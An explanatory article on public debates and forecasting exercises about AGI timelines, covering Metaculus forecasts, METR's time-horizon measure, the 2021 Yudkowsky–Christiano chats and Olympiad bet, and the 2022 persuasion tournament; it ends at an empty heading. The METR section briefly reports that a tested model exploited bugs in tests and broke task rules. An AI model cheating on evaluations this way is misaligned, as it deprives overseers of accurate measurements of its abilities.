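# Structured adversarial collaborations and public debates on AGI timelines

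## What is disputed about AGI timelines, and what structured exchange is meant to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work humans do. Some forecasters expect it within a year or two and others around the middle of the century, often after looking at the same evidence. Since 2021, people on opposite sides have tried to settle the disagreement through forecasting tournaments, moderated written dialogues, podcast debates, jointly written articles and bets for money.

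### Dates, distributions and definitions

In this field, a "timeline" is a person's probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches some defined milestone. The single date that people quote is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. Two people with the same median of 2035 would prepare quite differently if one is nearly sure the milestone will come in the 2030s and the other spreads the probability from next year to the next century.

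Two long-running questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, show how widely forecasts vary and how much the wording matters. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a fairly low bar. It requires success on a text-based Turing test, a test of language understanding, the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and an old video game. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a much higher bar. Its Turing test lasts two hours, and the system must also assemble a model car from instructions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, specifies that the judges can send images and audio as well as text. The table gives the community's quartiles in August 2025 and the medians on Metaculus' list of AGI questions as of 26 July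 2026.

| Question | 25% by (Aug 2025) | Median (Aug 2025) | 75% by (Aug 2025) | Median (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 9 Jan 2026 | 19 Apr 2027 | 5 Jun 2030 | 23 Aug 2028 |
| First general AI system | 28 Nov 2027 | July 2032 | Dec 2041 | Oct 2032 |

In 2025, largely the same sort of people on the same website gave dates five years apart because the questions differed. Forecasters call the exact, checkable wording of a question its operationalization, and much of any argument about timelines is about that wording.

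The median date for weakly general AI moved back sixteen months in less than a year, but the passage of time alone could account for all of that shift. By 9 January 2026, a quarter of the probability in the August forecast had expired without the event. A forecaster who learned nothing else would spread the remaining 75% proportionally over later dates, so the new median would fall where the old cumulative probability was 62.5% (25% + 37.5%). A straight line between the old median and the old upper quartile puts that point near November 2028, a little later than the crowd's actual July figure. That difference is not reliable evidence of a change in view, because the straight line is crude and the crowd's membership changes. Measuring how far a forecaster's view moved still requires subtracting the effect of elapsed time. The harder question had far less probability on the near term, and its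 median has barely shifted. It was September 2032 in a copy that the reference site Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026.

Many forecasters now avoid the term AGI and choose their own milestone. Some use "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it resembles a human mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists several other milestones that people confuse, including the point at which humans no longer take part in AI research and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

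This affects any estimate of how far apart serious forecasters are in late 2026. At the short end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect that in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown, there will be an AI researcher that a company would choose over the best human team working without AI. At the long end, the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, conditional on AGI arriving this century.

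The definitions account for some of those twenty-three years, but how many is disputed. Mowshowitz puts the chance of the AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks that once it exists it will quickly build the broader kind of system, so the two milestones would almost coincide. Someone who thinks that experiments, chips or contact with the physical world would slow this process can accept the early date for the researcher and still expect AGI decades later.

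### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute and, ideally, bring the two sides closer. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance. She also thinks there is a 25% chance that, by the end of next year, an AI system will have run a small software business for three months without help. If that happens, she would raise her estimate for AGI by 2040 to 80%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 40%.

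These numbers are coherent because her current estimate must equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each one is: 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 20% + 30% = 50%. If she had said 80% and 50%, the average would be 57.5%, and she should raise her estimate today without waiting for X.

She has a one-in-four chance of moving 30 points and a three-in-four chance of moving 10, so on average X will move her forecast by 15 points. Forecasters also use the expected squared error of a probability (the Brier score), which is 0.25 for her current forecast of 50%. After X resolves, her expected error is 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.22. By this measure, X removes about an eighth of her uncertainty, which is probably typical of what a single event in the next year or two can do for a question about 2040.

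Now suppose a sceptic gives AGI by 2040 only a 10% chance, so the gap between them is 40 points. If he also gives X a 25% chance, X cannot be expected to bring them together. The average of the two possible future gaps, weighted by the shared probabilities of X happening and not happening, must equal the present gap, so if X happening would narrow it, X not happening must widen it. If they disagree about X itself, the gap can narrow either way. Suppose he gives X a 5% chance, and would move to 67% on AGI if it happened and 7% if it didn't, which is also coherent because 0.05 × 67% + 0.95 × 7% = 10%. The gap then falls to 13 points if X happens and to 33 if it doesn't.

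So it helps to find an event to which the two sides assign different probabilities but which they would interpret in much the same way. Such events are hard to find because people who disagree about 2040 often agree about next year, and one side may treat a surprising result as decisive while the other attributes it to a quirk of the test.

### Adversarial collaboration

The best-known model for this kind of search comes from psychology. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term adversarial collaboration for a project in which opponents work together to design a test that both accept and try to reach a common conclusion. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* proposes doing the same for existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity. That risk is a different quantity from a date, but most of the difficulties carry over. Kahneman's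 stated aim was truth, while the post aims only for a joint belief. This seems wise, since the two parties in the example it cites had real experiments to draw on and still could not agree for eight years.

The main concern raised in the post is that people may join in bad faith, to prove the other side wrong. Another is that both sides may rely on thought experiments, with little data to settle the dispute. In the replies, one commenter doubts that many competent sceptics care enough to take part. Another points to a 2019 contest for adversarial collaborations on the blog Slate Star Codex, where coordination took a lot of work and many teams dropped out.

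Timelines make the joint test harder still, because AGI may be years or decades off, and by the time it arrives the answer will be of little use to anyone who had to plan. A forecast of 2028 will also soon look wrong if nothing happens, while only AGI itself can prove a forecast of 2050 wrong early. The parties can instead agree on near-term indicators to stand in for AGI's arrival, and say in advance how they would interpret each reading. The indicator that comes up most in recent exchanges is the time horizon.

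### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve for the agent's chance of success p on a task of human length t. In its simplest form the curve is

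p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where h is the 50% horizon (put t = h and p comes to one half) and k governs how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent with a two-hour horizon also does not have even odds on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and seventeen minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

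The trend attracts more attention than any single value. In the 2025 paper, METR's researchers found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024, and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. MIT Technology Review's November figure was four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These differences become large as they compound. A working year is about 2,000 hours, ten doublings above o3's two hours in April 2025. If the trend continued, models would get there in early 2031 at seven months per doubling, in the summer of 2028 at four months, and in autumn 2027 at 89 days.

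Meanwhile, the top end of the scale has become hard to measure. On 8 May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer. Once an agent solves most of those, the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50% lies beyond nearly all the data.

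The human task times are also noisy. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this noise might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60%. Cheating by models is a newer problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited bugs in the test or broke the task's rules.

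Outside analysts have tested METR's trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As a result, a straight line through the early years mixes easy doublings with hard ones.

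In November METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, METR had models design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful, though METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below" a year before. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

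The most contested point about the horizon is probably how well it carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that real tasks are far messier than benchmark tasks and that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. He relies largely on company data like that in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

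Fitting METR's curve to those four numbers, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. On this fit, the 50% horizon doubles roughly every five months, close to the benchmark's pace. The 80% horizon on the same rough fit hardly changes, which agrees with Naam, who looks at 80% success. Both results are weak evidence, because the fit uses only two data points for each month and the 80% figures fall well outside the range that OpenAI measured.

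The distinction between level and pace still matters for timelines. If performance on real work lags the benchmark by a constant factor of eight, the delay is three doublings, or about a year at four months each, which is small in a dispute about decades. If reliable performance on real work is growing much more slowly than performance on the benchmark, the lag increases every year and long timelines become considerably more plausible.

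## The 2021 discussions between Yudkowsky, Christiano and Cotra

In the autumn of 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated AI forecasts in chatrooms, in one of the earliest long public exchanges on the subject. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long argued that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had recently founded the Alignment Research Center. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, joined them for part of the debate.

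Yudkowsky, Christiano and Cotra argued mainly about takeoff, meaning how suddenly the world will change as AI approaches and passes human ability. This is a separate question from when AGI will arrive or how likely catastrophe is, and they had no procedure for recording their estimates of either before and after the discussions. Timelines came up through Cotra's 2020 forecast and a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

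### How the chats worked

*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute among the other participants. Ngo had asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. On 14 September, Yudkowsky typed his objections in the chat as he read the essay, then discussed it with Christiano. Cotra joined on 20 September, and MIRI dates Yudkowsky and Christiano's closing conversation to between 19 October and 27 November.

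Bensinger lightly edited the logs and posted them in chronological order on the forum LessWrong as *2021 MIRI Conversations*, with Matthew Graves helping to format them. MIRI describes the transcripts as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Participants added comments afterwards, so a September conversation can include a remark from late November. The chats had little of the discipline that Kahneman wanted from adversarial collaborators, since Yudkowsky and Christiano began without a test they both accepted and spent much of the autumn looking for one.

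### Two pictures of takeoff

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world gradually, as farming and industry had.

Christiano's position is called slow takeoff, which is slightly misleading because the position implies that AI transforms the world sooner than it would in a fast takeoff. He thinks the real disagreement is about the years before superintelligence exists. He expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so people would live through an unprecedented economic boom while AI was still well short of superintelligence.

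Christiano argues that before anyone builds a machine that does something extremely well, someone usually builds one that does it slightly worse. If the task is valuable, the slightly worse machine is valuable too, and it attracts money and engineers. The engineers find the easy improvements early, so few large ones remain for a single team to stumble on later. Sudden jumps should therefore be rare in crowded fields and more common in neglected ones, and AI will be a very crowded field by the time it could transform the economy.

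Yudkowsky accepts that the inputs may grow smoothly, but he doubts that their effects will. Some abilities might be worth little until several components work together, as a pile of uranium does little until it reaches critical mass. The economy also absorbs new tools slowly, so weaker systems may raise output only slightly. Once an AI can do AI research, its progress no longer depends on the speed of human researchers. So the world could look fairly ordinary until close to the end.

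Christiano asked Yudkowsky why, even if an AI developed in isolation from people, this self-contained civilization would make almost no progress and then suddenly very rapid progress. Bensinger challenged Christiano's side by suggesting that there may be some reachable algorithm, unlike current ones, that can do science at a human level without enormous computing power. He argued that whether such an algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, and that the usual low impact of innovations is not obviously evidence about it.

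### Why past examples didn't settle it

Yudkowsky and Christiano drew different conclusions from human evolution. Yudkowsky argued that a few million years of fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to space travel, while chimpanzees never came close. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting for technological ability, so apes had no reason to be good at it. AI companies do select for useful work at every step, so he expected their progress to be much smoother.

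Yudkowsky and Christiano had a similar disagreement about Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, years before many people expected it, and Yudkowsky considered this a clear example of a jump. Christiano thought he was overestimating its size. He asked Yudkowsky to predict what a graph of the strength of chess programs over time would look like, and whether it would show a noticeable jump when neural networks arrived. Chess was a sensible comparison because programmers had worked hard on it for decades, while Go had attracted far less effort. Christiano's theory allows for jumps in neglected fields, so AlphaGo alone could not refute it.

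In their closing conversation, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a system that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. If true, he wrote, this was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of modern AI. He added that he was having trouble working out how many frames MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, would have needed to do as well. That comparison matters because a jump in performance can only be measured against the earlier trend.

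The theory that progress in crowded fields follows visible trends can also be refuted whenever a trend breaks, while the theory that trends sometimes break unpredictably loses very little support when one continues. Yudkowsky said he found it hard to name novel events to which he gave more than a 75% chance, because the future is not that easy to predict. This position is coherent, but it makes his view difficult to score. A reader who went back over part of the logs years later thought Christiano came out mildly ahead, because he had predicted more revenue and investment before AGI and a smoother rise in coding ability, but found the comparison hard to make because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

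### Cotra's biological anchors

The discussions concerned the shape of AI progress, while the dispute over dates was about a report that Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Her method, known as biological anchors, estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with today's techniques, and then when somebody could afford it.

Nobody knows the amount directly, so Cotra used the brain as a guide. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, which is about 10^24 operations (roughly 10^15 a second for a billion seconds, or about thirty years). The anchor at the other extreme is the computation of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, about 10^41 operations. Her estimates for training a neural network of about the brain's size fall between these two, and vary with how long a task the system must learn to carry out before it gets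 feedback. She weighted the anchors and combined them into one probability distribution.

Three trends then close the gap between what training needs and what a developer can buy. Better algorithms reduce the computation required, chips get cheaper, and budgets grow. If training needs G times the computation that a developer can afford today, and the three trends contribute a, c and b doublings a year, the wait in years is

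T = log₂(G) / (a + c + b)

A millionfold gap is about 20 doublings. If, for illustration, each of the three trends doubles every two and a half years, together they supply 1.2 doublings a year and close the gap in about 17 years. If algorithms improved twofold every year instead, it would take 11. A forecast built this way is bound to be wide, because the lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 factors of ten apart, which would take 47 years to cover at the original pace. It would really take longer, because budgets cannot keep doubling once they take up a noticeable share of the economy.

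Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives Cotra's results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), published on 1 December, attacks forecasts of AGI based on comparisons with the brain. It is a series of imaginary dialogues, beginning in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared computers with brains and projected strong AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky argues that machines do not use computation the way brains do, so the amount a brain needs tells us very little about the amount an AI will need, which depends on methods nobody has yet invented. He also believes that people can often foresee that a technology will come eventually, but can almost never say when until it is about two years away.

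Yudkowsky anticipated the defence that the estimate is a soft upper bound, and gave it to a character representing Open Philanthropy. The character argues that if known methods would work by a certain date with enough computation, some better method will probably succeed sooner. Yudkowsky replies that if Open Philanthropy expects a better method to come first, it already knows that its date is too late. If instead its ignorance of how to build AI raises the computation needed above the biological figure, the date is not an upper bound. He treated this argument as separate from his opinion, based on his own model, that Cotra's dates were too late. He gave few dates of his own, though Astral Codex Ten mentions that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

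Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied soon afterwards that he sympathized with parts of the essay but disagreed with it overall. He wrote that Yudkowsky had mostly criticized assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how developers would build transformative AI, and had misread how her estimates of computation related to a forecast of dates. He said that Cotra's method was the biggest influence on his own timelines apart from his trust in other people's views.

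The two sides disagree about whether a quantity only loosely related to the answer is better than none. Karnofsky's case seems stronger for a foundation that has to budget for some range of dates, but Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing the importance of scale and the current boom, and judges that her assumptions mostly held up better than her challengers' did. It also concludes that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", and Cotra has since moved to much earlier dates.

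### The search for a bet

By late 2021 Christiano wanted to bet on almost anything. He said this was largely because he was frustrated at hearing Yudkowsky repeat that "people like Paul get surprised by reality", which Christiano thought was nonsense.

Yudkowsky proposed several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. These were ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within a four-year period at some point before the world ended, and $10 trillion being spent on training a single AI model. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, and he did not expect a $10 trillion training run until after humanity had already faced the danger from AI.

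Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about economic growth. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, offered 25% on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, provided that automation was the cause. Yudkowsky could collect only if the world came so close to its end that there was no longer time for four such years, and Christiano admitted that paying out at that point was unsatisfying.

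Yudkowsky and Christiano's other attempts to find a bet failed because they expected nearly the same things over the next few years. Their theories make different predictions only near the arrival of very powerful AI, when a bet is of little use. They also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make a striking prediction of his own. They could not find "any clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

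### The Olympiad bet

The one bet they made grew out of a comment thread in November 2021. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised if AI made shocking progress on theorem-proving in 2023 and then met the "IMO grand challenge" in 2024, which requires an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for the best school students. Someone pointed out that Metaculus forecasters put the chance of this by 2025 at about 8%, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled that to at least 16%.

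Christiano first thought an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within the same week after looking up past problems and medal thresholds, before any new AI result appeared. In the final terms, which he published in February 2022, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold under the challenge's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave 16%. No money was at stake, unlike in some later bets on AI progress.

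Christiano also gave a 4% chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years, and Yudkowsky gave no probability for this. Problem 6 would normally count as the hardest. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra.

Yudkowsky and Christiano measured the stakes in "epistemic credit". Whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability gains the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of his probability to the other's. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08), or 1 bit, and an observer who had trusted the two equally would then give him twice Christiano's weight. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), about an eighth of a bit, and the observer would give him about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight.

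A commenter objected that this was far too large a shift for a question neither man had spent much effort on, and suggested a factor of 1.05 for a Yudkowsky win. Christiano largely agreed, moved the weights into a footnote, and said it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

The bet was a weak test even by the bettors' own estimates. Christiano's expected gain, by his probabilities, was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. Yudkowsky's, by his, was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. Both had reason to think that an observer would probably learn almost nothing from the outcome.

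Christiano also wrote that gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard, sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Given his 8% probability of gold, the averaging rule for cruxes implies that a failure should have lowered the 2040 figure only to about 23.7%, because 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% = 25%. On average, he could expect the figure to move by 2.4 points. He acknowledged that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem-proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, the question the two men had been arguing about all autumn.

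Some commenters gave higher odds than either Yudkowsky or Christiano. One put the chance of gold at 30%, and another thought most deep-learning researchers would go above 16%. Christiano said he was uneasy that his own number was the unusual one. The most useful objection came from a former Olympiad medallist who had sat on the jury of a comparable contest. He argued that winning a gold medal and solving the hardest problem are very different targets. He thought a specialized program might score 35 out of 42 points on the 2015 exam without coming close to solving the hard combinatorics problem.

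### July 2025

AI first came close in 2024, when specialized systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 points, a silver-level result, though they took longer than the contest allows. They solved problem 6 but not problem 3, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Christiano had said beforehand that a bronze or silver result would not surprise him.

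A play-money market on the bet stood at 45% shortly before the 2025 contest. On the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that he would concede if someone credibly announced that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough problems for gold without partial credit. The AI would have four and a half hours for each day's paper. It could write ordinary or formal proofs and generate many candidate answers, as long as it chose the final one itself. A company could grade its own entry if the result looked defensible.

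Yudkowsky had once spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", but never said how this fitted with the condition that the system be built before the contest. Christiano preferred to keep that condition, and thought he would have given a probability of about 10% without it.

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, and Google DeepMind followed on Monday. Each company's general-purpose language model solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reproduces OpenAI's account that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists marked the proofs for OpenAI. Google's model also worked within the time limit, and the Olympiad's coordinators marked its answers. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google's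 score.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such results can depend heavily on the conditions, such as extra time, outside hints or the quiet withdrawal of failed attempts. His caution applies more to OpenAI, which had not arranged its test with the organizers. But Christiano's terms required only one success, and Google's entry alone seems to satisfy them. Google had given its model good solutions to earlier problems and general advice on Olympiad questions, but the terms did not forbid this.

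Yudkowsky won the bet on gold. Christiano had put a 4% chance on an AI solving the hardest problem, and neither model solved Problem 6, a difficult combinatorics question. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome "not super clear cut" for this reason. That is a fair comment on what Christiano had doubted, but there is little doubt that the written terms for gold were met.

The medal was partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. Over 15% of the human contestants solved problem 3, a larger share than in any of the previous ten years. On a harder exam, the same models might have won silver, which would have reversed the result of the bet.

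The method surprised people. Christiano had expected that any gold medal would probably go to a more traditional theorem-prover in a year with convenient problems. OpenAI instead credited general techniques for training a model to reason for hours, and Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a three-person team had taken up the project only a few months earlier. This fits Christiano's earlier statement that a gold medal would suggest engineering effort matters more to takeoff than slow, steady scaling.

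Christiano confirmed the result, and the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour. Before the contest, Christiano had written that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years was "near the 90th percentile" of what he expected, so he had probably made much of his update before the medal. In 2025, one reader who returned to Christiano's post setting out the bet wrote that he had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

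## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A few months after Christiano published the terms of the Olympiad bet, researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) set up a far larger exchange, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants and 172 questions. The tournament was mainly about risk, such as the chance that nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI would kill much of humanity by 2100, but a few questions were about when AI would reach certain milestones. The organizers also tracked how participants' probabilities changed during the discussion, which nobody had done for the 2021 chats.

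### Who took part, and how

Eighty-nine of the participants were superforecasters, people who had forecast unusually accurately in earlier tournaments held by the Good Judgment Project. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led that project, helped organize the XPT. The other eighty participants were experts. Thirty-two worked on AI, twelve on biological risks, twelve on nuclear weapons, and nine on climate, and fifteen studied long-run threats to humanity in general. The organizers call people "domain experts" only on questions in their own field.

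Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters then joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. Next, the organizers mixed the teams, and superforecasters and experts argued with each other. Each mixed team then read another team's arguments, and participants could revise their forecasts once more. Every team had to write a "rationale" summarizing the main arguments behind its members' different forecasts.

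Forecasters can easily be paid for accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two, but they can't wait until 2100 to be paid. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock and two co-authors, 2022) had proposed rewarding them for predicting other forecasters' judgments instead, and the XPT used this method, called reciprocal scoring, for its long-run questions. It relies on the idea that if two groups are both looking for the truth, the truth is usually the best guide to what the other group will say, but it doesn't penalize errors that both groups share. People who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to do well on short-range questions, though nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

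The organizers also gave prizes for good rationales, to reward arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, not just arguments that persuaded people.

### When AGI would arrive

One question left the definition of AGI to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, by asking for the probability that he would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. He would be 127 in 2100, so participants presumably answered for that year as if he would still be alive.

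Forecasters also predicted when "advanced AI" would arrive. To qualify, a single publicly known system would have to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post Hadshar wrote with FRI, gives each group's median forecasts at the end of the tournament.

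| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Year of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |

The two groups' forecasts for 2100 nearly agree, so they disagreed mostly about how soon AGI would arrive. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 figures puts the 50% point for AGI at about 2056 for all experts and 2077 for superforecasters. The samples were small. Around thirty superforecasters answered each question, but only nine AI domain experts gave a date for advanced AI and only five answered the Bostrom question, so the 9% for 2030 is the median of five answers.

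Both groups expected advanced AI later than Metaculus forecasters did. When the XPT closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus forecast was 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for the harder version of the question. The XPT's checklist was between the two in difficulty, yet the superforecasters' date for it was twenty years later than the Metaculus date for the harder version.

Some of the superforecasters' other answers can be used as inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. Combined with Cotra's own estimates of the computation that training needs, they give about a 20% chance that a developer can afford transformative AI by 2050, compared with Cotra's 2020 figure of about 46%. The model's median date becomes roughly 2080, while Cotra had by then moved hers to 2040. Part of the disagreement was therefore about fairly ordinary trends, although the superforecasters never endorsed the model.

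After the tournament, FRI sent participants an unpaid survey, which they answered without discussion. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the economy as profoundly as such systems would. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070 and experts gave it 25%. Linear interpolation between the Bostrom forecasts gives about 42% and 61% for the same year. Far more people answered the survey than the Bostrom question, which may explain some of the difference, but the change in wording seems to have changed the superforecasters' probability by a factor of about three. The two groups differed from each other by a factor of at most about two on either question.

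Some of the survey answers contradict each other. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. The experts' figures were 16% and 10%. An event cannot become less likely over a longer period, so at least some people answered the two questions inconsistently. Both groups also sounded more confident about AGI when asked whether they agreed it would arise than when asked for a probability. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, but only 26% gave it even odds by 2070.

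In the team rationales, forecasters who expected AGI early pointed to the pace of recent progress and to scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers train them with more computation and data. Those who expected it late thought that scaling might stop working, that training data might run short, or that the last part of the problem might be the hardest. They also cited the poor record of past AI forecasts, including those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. One argument for late dates was that we may live in a simulation in which nobody can build AGI. Forecasters who expected AGI late also doubted that AI systems could generalize, and others replied by citing Gato, a DeepMind model that performed hundreds of different tasks with one network. Both sides mentioned war, which could speed up AGI by starting an arms race or delay it by interrupting research.

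### Dates and extinction

The gap on AI extinction was much wider. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, AI domain experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. Most of these forecasters thought AGI would very likely exist by then.

Superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction estimate when they assumed that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. This allows a rough check on how much of their disagreement with the experts about risk came from their disagreement about dates. Their overall extinction estimate was 0.38%, and they gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. If AGI by 2070 raises the extinction estimate fourfold, to 1.52%, their estimate without it must be about 0.21%, because 0.13 × 1.52% + 0.87 × 0.21% is about 0.38%. If they adopted the experts' 25% chance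 of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their overall estimate would rise to 0.25 × 1.52% + 0.75 × 0.21%, or a little over 0.5%.

This arithmetic is approximate because group medians don't combine exactly, but the result is so far from 3% that most of the disagreement about extinction must have been about what would happen once AGI existed. A superforecaster could have accepted all the experts' dates for AGI and still thought the experts were far too worried. Even so, both groups ranked AI as a priority for additional resources.

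The extinction figures may also be less stable than the dates. FRI separately asked members of the public about extinction in two formats, and their estimates were about a million times lower in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. An FRI employee thought the tournament's participants were probably less vulnerable to this, since experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is likely true, but a much smaller effect could still account for an eightfold gap.

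### Why the arguments failed to persuade

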